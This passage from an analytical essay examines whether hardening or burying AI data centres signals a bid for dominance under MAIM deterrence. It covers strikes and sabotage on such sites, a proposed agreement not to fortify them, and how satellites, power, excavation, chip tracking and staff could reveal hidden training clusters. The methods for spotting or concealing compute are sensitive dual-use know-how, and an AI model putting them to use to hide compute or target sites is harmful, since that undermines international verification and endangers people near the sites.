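Iran is also an awkward example for Hendrycks and Khoja. Sabotage and air strikes set its programme back, but Iran then dug more and allowed less inspection, and outsiders lost track of the uranium. A state whose data centres had suffered a few rounds of "intermediate" sabotage might react in the same way, and would then fit their description of a belligerent whatever its original intentions.

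Refusing inspectors would also be weaker evidence of hostile intent at an AI site than at an enrichment plant. On Coe and Vaynman's account, a refusal is suspicious only to the extent that inspection would have been safe for the state refusing it. An inspector who counts centrifuges learns little about how to build one, but a visitor to an AI laboratory might leave with information worth billions. Arnold warns that, in practice, monitoring a rival's progress could become indistinguishable from stealing its secrets.

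### Reasons to harden in 2026

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so owners can no longer dismiss such an attack as far-fetched. These were commercial sites, and being within range and owned by an American company was enough to make them targets, even without a bid for dominance.

The threat came up in Washington five months later, when Stokes's report appeared on 27 August. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was one of several alarming accounts of it. The report's summary is milder than the headlines and doesn't mention bombing. It recommends that officials rehearse the circumstances in which America might step in to keep China from reaching AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first.

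The body of the report goes further, stating that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes also wrote that a country behind in the race might try to sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to the French account *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies including the Pentagon should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify strikes.

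William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that it would be the height of recklessness to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would respond to an attack on its data centres by firing missiles at the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese news report *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆* (三立新聞網). Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, but Chinese planners deciding how thick to make a data centre's roof have now heard an American think tank discuss bombing such sites.

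Under MAIM, as with enrichment plants, each credible threat of attack makes an owner's defences weaker evidence of its aims. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that preparing attacks on rival data centres is part of the job of a country's cyber forces, even when little is at stake. If so, every large training site is already a target in somebody's plans.

How much weaker depends on what the owner builds. Suppose a company has a training site worth $40 billion and could spend $1 billion on air defences, thicker walls and spare power. That spending is worthwhile if the chance of a ruinous attack that it would prevent is above 2.5 per cent over the site's life. After the bombings in the Gulf, an owner there could easily believe the risk is that high. Deep burial that cost another $40 billion would not be worthwhile unless an attack was certain, even without counting the delay.

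A rival should therefore learn almost nothing from a data centre with a strong roof and a missile battery. It can learn more from deep burial, mainly that a government is probably paying. That government may want dominance, or it may have been persuaded by people like Deptula that its armed forces can't do without the site. Delaney lists hardened data centres among the policies for people who would rather see America race than submit to MAIM, but the next item on his list is convincing China that America doesn't plan to crush it. A country that followed both pieces of advice would bury its data centres while trying to reassure its rival.

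### An agreement not to fortify

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposed agreement could make burial much better evidence of a bid for dominance than it is now. At present, a state that buries a training site breaks no promise, and its rivals have to guess how frightened it is. If it had agreed to leave its sites exposed, it would lose the agreement by burying one, and perhaps its rivals' restraint too. Like a penalty for burying enrichment plants, that loss would help to separate states seeking dominance from states acting out of fear, a separation that MAIM already assumes.

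The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for agreed vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited missile defences so that each could still retaliate against the other. But each side kept a deterrent that made the exposure tolerable. A state that left its AI sites vulnerable would be trusting its rival to attack only in response to a real bid for dominance, and to judge this from evidence that Arnold and MIRI think will be poor.

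Leaving AI training sites unfortified to reassure a rival would also expose them to everyone else. China and the United States might promise each other not to fortify, but that promise would not bind Iran or Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of keeping up. An American company in the Gulf would reasonably refuse to take down its air defences to reassure Beijing. A workable agreement would probably have to allow protection against drones and small missiles, and forbid only burying sites too deep for a great power's bombs to destroy.

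Negotiators would then need to settle where ordinary protection ends, and whether the limit covers computer security as well as physical hardening. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and interfere if necessary. That would also make it easier for criminals and smaller states to steal from the laboratories. According to CNAS, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, where the two governments could raise the matter.

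## What a rival could learn about a hardened or undeclared AI site

If China and the United States agreed not to fortify their AI sites, each would have to check the other's compliance mostly from a distance. Outsiders who studied Fordow knew how many centrifuges Iran planned to install and roughly how much uranium each could enrich, which was enough to rule out the plant as a source of fuel for power stations. Analysts can often estimate the capacity of an AI data centre about as well, but its capacity reveals very little about what the owner is using the site for.

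### Measuring a data centre from satellite images

Epoch AI, a research group, catalogues large AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

The cooling equipment is a good guide to capacity, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

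IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is what the computers and their network use, and the overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting. Dividing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, and the water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same.

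The specifications suggest that Epoch AI's power model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but in practice Epoch expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

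The same methods work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began after an official ceremony. Analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because coloured streaks in a satellite image showed its fans turning. Later they looked for water vapour and parked cars too. By August 2026 they estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

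Epoch AI gives no error range for Horinger, but an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put its power between about 120 and 240 MW. Its computing capacity is less certain because it also depends on which Huawei chips it uses and how full the racks are. Still, an error of this size would matter little to a rival. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and multiplying by 1.4 would raise that only to 10 per cent.

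### What burial would hide

Huawei made little effort to hide Horinger. If it had put the computers inside a mountain, analysts could not have seen the size of the halls or watched the buildings fill up, but they would still have had several other signs to look for.

The most important clue is heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that modern AI racks use so much power in so little space that the cooling equipment has to sit outside, where it can release hot air or water vapour. An owner could instead pump the heat into a lake or river, which would spread it out. A few sites also have no obvious outdoor equipment. Amazon's standard buildings show no cooling fans from above but can house tens of thousands of AI chips, so a hill with no visible fans could still contain a data centre.

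Power is easier to disguise. A constant 10 MW load could belong to a paper mill, a hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. A load of several hundred megawatts has fewer innocent explanations, but a state could hide it by running buried cables from a power station it owns. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests getting power grid data through espionage, since energy use indicates how much computing a site is doing.

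Digging halls with 30,000 square metres of floor and 7-metre ceilings would produce at least 210,000 cubic metres of rock, or 21,000 lorry loads of 10 cubic metres each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that governments already have ways of detecting underground construction. The amount of rock sets a rough limit on what could fit inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of 2,000 square metres for 10 MW of AI hardware, so halls of this size could hold about 150 MW, nearly as much as Horinger, if the owner could cool it. But a rival couldn't tell from the amount of rock whether the halls were for AI hardware or something else, such as ammunition.

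A rival can also use chip purchases to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, so a company could openly buy 100,000 chips and still hide them in a tunnel.

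Workers may be the hardest source of information to control. In July 2025, about 3,000 people from many organisations were working on site at Abilene. A buried site would probably need more, and any of them could talk, as an oil executive did about Dimona.

#### How small a hidden site could be

Smaller sites are harder to detect, so a rival's chance of finding a worrying one depends a lot on how large a site must be to cause worry. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how easily outsiders could find sites of different sizes. The last two columns of the table add how long each site would take to do a given amount of training, assuming its chips run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The figure of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is the lowest limit on a training run in the proposed agreements the two researchers compare. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took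 about 500 times as many.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 5 months | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 15 days | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too large for the building | 1.5 days | 2 years |
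| 100,000 | 100 MW | About ten times as much cooling | 3.5 hours | 10 weeks |

If the owner isn't hiding anything, satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. This is based on one study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner trying to hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would find it difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do better than the public research Koopmanschap and Barten relied on.

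A site small enough to hide easily could therefore break a strict treaty but could not train a frontier model from scratch in a useful time. The gap is widening, because the computing used for frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. A sneak-out is more plausible if the hidden site only has to complete work begun elsewhere. Fordow's planners apparently meant to use uranium already partly enriched at another plant, and a secret cluster could likewise take a model trained elsewhere and train it further for a forbidden purpose. Presumably for this reason, the agreement that limits a whole training run to 10<sup>24</sup> operations would allow only a tenth as many for further training. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

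### Why capacity excludes so little

Fordow's small size counted against an innocent purpose. At an AI site, small size counts against the purpose rivals fear most, training a frontier model, because a small site can't do that in a reasonable time. A large site could be training such a model, answering customers' questions, running military simulations or doing all three.

Epoch AI's *Data centers* defines them as sites that may experiment on, train or deploy AI models, without separating these uses. Even when a site is in the open, companies keep its uses fairly private. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Horinger, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". AI companies rent computing from one another, and the terms for a particular site are often secret.

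Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. Epoch AI managed to at Horinger, because two of the site's three zones had enough cooling for AI and the third did not. This method works if the owner builds for dense AI racks and leaves the cooling in view. A rival could then tell what kind of computer is inside, but not what the owner runs on it.

An owner can also switch a cluster from serving customers to training within a day, much faster than Iran could have rearranged the piping at Fordow. A rival that correctly worked out what a site was doing could therefore be wrong about it a month later.

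### Better clues than size

A site that customers cannot connect to would be more suspicious than one that is merely large. A rival might look for such a site by studying data cables or intercepting traffic. Distance from cities would not show whether a site serves customers, because companies can build wherever power is cheap and still serve users far away. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

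A site that was truly isolated could not be serving the public, but it could still have other innocent uses. A company might keep customers off the cluster where it trains its next commercial model, and a tax office might isolate its computers to protect records. A state could also disguise a secret project by renting out part of the site. Israel may have similarly used its small reactor at Soreq as camouflage for Dimona.

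Military control of a site seems more telling, but a link to the armed forces is weak evidence of it because such links are common. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence, and SCSP, an American think tank, found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres (about one in ten) had documented ties to the military, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. If a typical project involved five of these organisations, chosen at random, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of including at least one with such ties, so a rival that treated any tie as a warning would suspect nearly half the country's AI data centres.

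If soldiers ran a site, that would be stronger evidence that it serves a military purpose. But armies have many uses for computing short of superintelligence, such as the unmanned systems and command platforms that Strider and SCSP mention. A superintelligence project might also not be under military control, since the American projects that openly aim at superintelligence belong to companies.

Staff may be a better clue than either. Koopmanschap and Barten list monitoring where researchers work as one way to find hidden capacity. The number of specialists Israel was training helped reveal Dimona. If a country's leading AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to a town with a new tunnel, that would be stronger evidence of an ambitious AI project than the tunnel alone. These changes still wouldn't show whether their government meant to dominate others or was afraid of falling behind.

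### What "undeclared" would mean

In the IAEA's view, Fordow was legally undeclared because Code 3.1 required Iran to report it. No state appears to have a similar duty to report its AI training sites to another. In the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, states would declare chips when they joined a future agreement. Their paper doesn't survey existing law, so it doesn't rule out a narrower duty.

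Companies often have to tell local officials about a site. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments put these permits online, where a foreign analyst can read them. An American site of that size with no permit would be odd, but a missing permit means nothing in a country that doesn't publish permits. Absence from Epoch AI's catalogue isn't suspicious either, because on 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered only an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent.

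The proposed agreements would work roughly as nuclear safeguards do, by requiring states to declare the chips they already have and place them under monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and everyone would then search for any missing chips. Wasil and colleagues propose checking customs records as well as satellite images and energy data, and having states promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring, in terms much like those of SALT I.

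*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes inspections of suspect sites and a check borrowed from the IAEA, in which inspectors compare a building with its declared design to make sure that an open data centre has no hidden rooms containing a second cluster. Such a check might have revealed the separation plant under Dimona if Israel had allowed it.

A rival could infer more from an undeclared site if the agreement set a high threshold for reporting. The strictest of the eight proposals would start monitoring at 16 H100 chips, or about two servers. A university could easily forget to report two servers, and that breach would be closer to Iran's late paperwork for its Darkhovin reactor than to its concealment of Fordow. If the duty to report began at 100,000 chips, nobody could overlook it, and failing to report a site would be strong evidence of deliberate concealment.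 But such a high threshold would miss smaller hidden sites that were already quite capable. As algorithms improve, negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each breach would then be weaker evidence of intent.

A rival could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. After the attacks on data centres in the Gulf, a government could worry about this without planning anything its rivals would object to.

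### A command complex near Beijing and a company's caves in Guizhou

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a huge military complex south-west of Beijing. Satellite images showed large-scale work starting in mid-2024, with deep holes that military experts thought were for hardened bunkers (AsiaNews, 2025). A former American intelligence official told the newspaper that the "size, scale and partially buried characteristics" suggested a new wartime command post, according to a copy of the article in the forum thread *Beijing Military City*. But Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher in Taipei quoted by Asia Times, thought the project was bigger than a military school and looked more administrative.

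Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data centre for developing AGI. A command post would explain the guards and the secrecy. The site covers about 1,500 acres, compared with the 92 acres he gives for a campus Meta is planning in Louisiana. A nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. He also thought that training AGI would favour one very large site, because chips in different places lose time communicating.

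Webster presented this as his personal opinion. He conceded that his review, which he called preliminary and non-specialist, had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex, but added that a Communist Party committed to a secret programme would try to conceal any evidence.

Webster shows that the complex could hold a data centre, but not that it probably does. The comparison with Meta is also less striking than it looks, because 92 acres seems to be the floor space of Meta's buildings rather than the area of its land, and OpenAI's Abilene site covers 875 acres. More importantly, Webster accepts that the complex is probably a wartime command post. That would have needed the digging and secrecy anyway, so neither is evidence of a further use.

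The lake would help less than he implies. A site the size of Horinger would warm a lake of 10 million cubic metres by about a third of a degree a day if the lake lost no heat to the air. A site about the size of Colossus 2 would warm it several times faster. Infrared images might reveal the warming, as might a patch of water that stayed free of ice all winter.

How much the lack of evidence should count depends on how hard anyone has looked, as with the American visits to Dimona. If an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that the complex hides a large AI site, a fruitless search should reduce this to about 2 per cent if the search had an 80 per cent chance of finding such a site, but only to about 8 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance. Someone who assumes that China would hide every trace will stay at 10 per cent however many searches fail. Construction began only in 2024, so some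 traces may not have had time to appear. The most useful sign to watch for would be new power lines with far more capacity than a headquarters needs.

Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging service WeChat, also dug into a hill, and did so openly. In 2018 DatacenterDynamics reported that the company had carved out more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels in Guizhou province, partly from natural caves, reportedly to the highest standards of civil air defence. Each of the five entrances, about 15 metres high, was to have a metal gate built to survive most disasters and attacks. Tencent first announced the site as an April Fool's joke about an AI goose farm. State television broadcast the construction work, and Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, called the site "the safest data center in China".

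Deng's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* covered the tunnels as a business story about a poor province attracting technology companies. Tencent chose the hill for ordinary reasons: it wanted to protect its most important data, and outside air could cool the servers for about 70 per cent of the year. Neither article treated the tunnels as a sign of hostile intent.

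Openness may not be the reason Tencent's tunnels caused less alarm than the Beijing site, though it might have made a difference for Iran. Tencent is a company, the Beijing site belongs to the army, and in 2018 few people expected data centres to decide a contest between great powers. An American official learning of the tunnels today might be more worried, especially after reading that governments should agree not to fortify such places. That agreement would probably prohibit Tencent's caves, but it would allow an ordinary warehouse full of the newest chips.

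Tencent could also later use the caves for something other than what it announced. Ordinary servers use about 10 kilowatts per rack and can be cooled with air, but a rack of recent AI chips uses more than 100 and needs liquid cooling. Turning the caves into a modern training site would therefore require much more power and almost certainly new cooling equipment outside. Analysts could look for both to judge whether Tencent had converted the site, and they wouldn't need to learn anything more about the rock.
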